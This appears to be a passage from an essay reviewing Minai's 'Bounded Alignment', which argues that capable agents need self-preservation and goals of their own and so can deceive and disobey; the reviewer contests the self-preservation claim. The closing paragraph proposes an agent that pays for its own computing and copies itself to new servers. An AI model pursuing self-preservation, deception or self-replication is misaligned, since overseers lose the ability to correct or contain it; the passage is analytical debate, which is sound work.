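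In *Bounded Alignment* (2025), Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, argues that designers can't leave such drives out of a generally intelligent agent. Without curiosity, goals of its own and a sense of self-preservation, the agent couldn't succeed in a dangerous, changing world. Even a good robot waiter, Minai argues, would need self-motivation and creativity. The same qualities would allow an agent to deceive and disobey, so Minai concludes that the most we can expect is "bounded alignment", behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone, like that of well-behaved people and trained animals.

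The claim about self-preservation looks too strong. A robot waiter can recharge and avoid the stairs as part of serving tables, and today's coding agents work through long assignments without hunger or fear. Minai could answer that a programming task is much more predictable than a restaurant. Acting acceptably "almost always" is also a less reassuring standard for software than for waiters. If a widely used system takes a billion actions a day and one in a million is unacceptable, it takes a thousand unacceptable actions daily.

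Hossaini and people who fear capable software should be able to agree about one design, an agent that must earn money for its own computing and can copy itself to new servers. It could plan, and it would seek energy and reproduce, though only by paying for both. Its designers could make it need money with a few lines of code and a bank account. People would be more likely to detect it from records of who pays for servers than by measuring electricity use.
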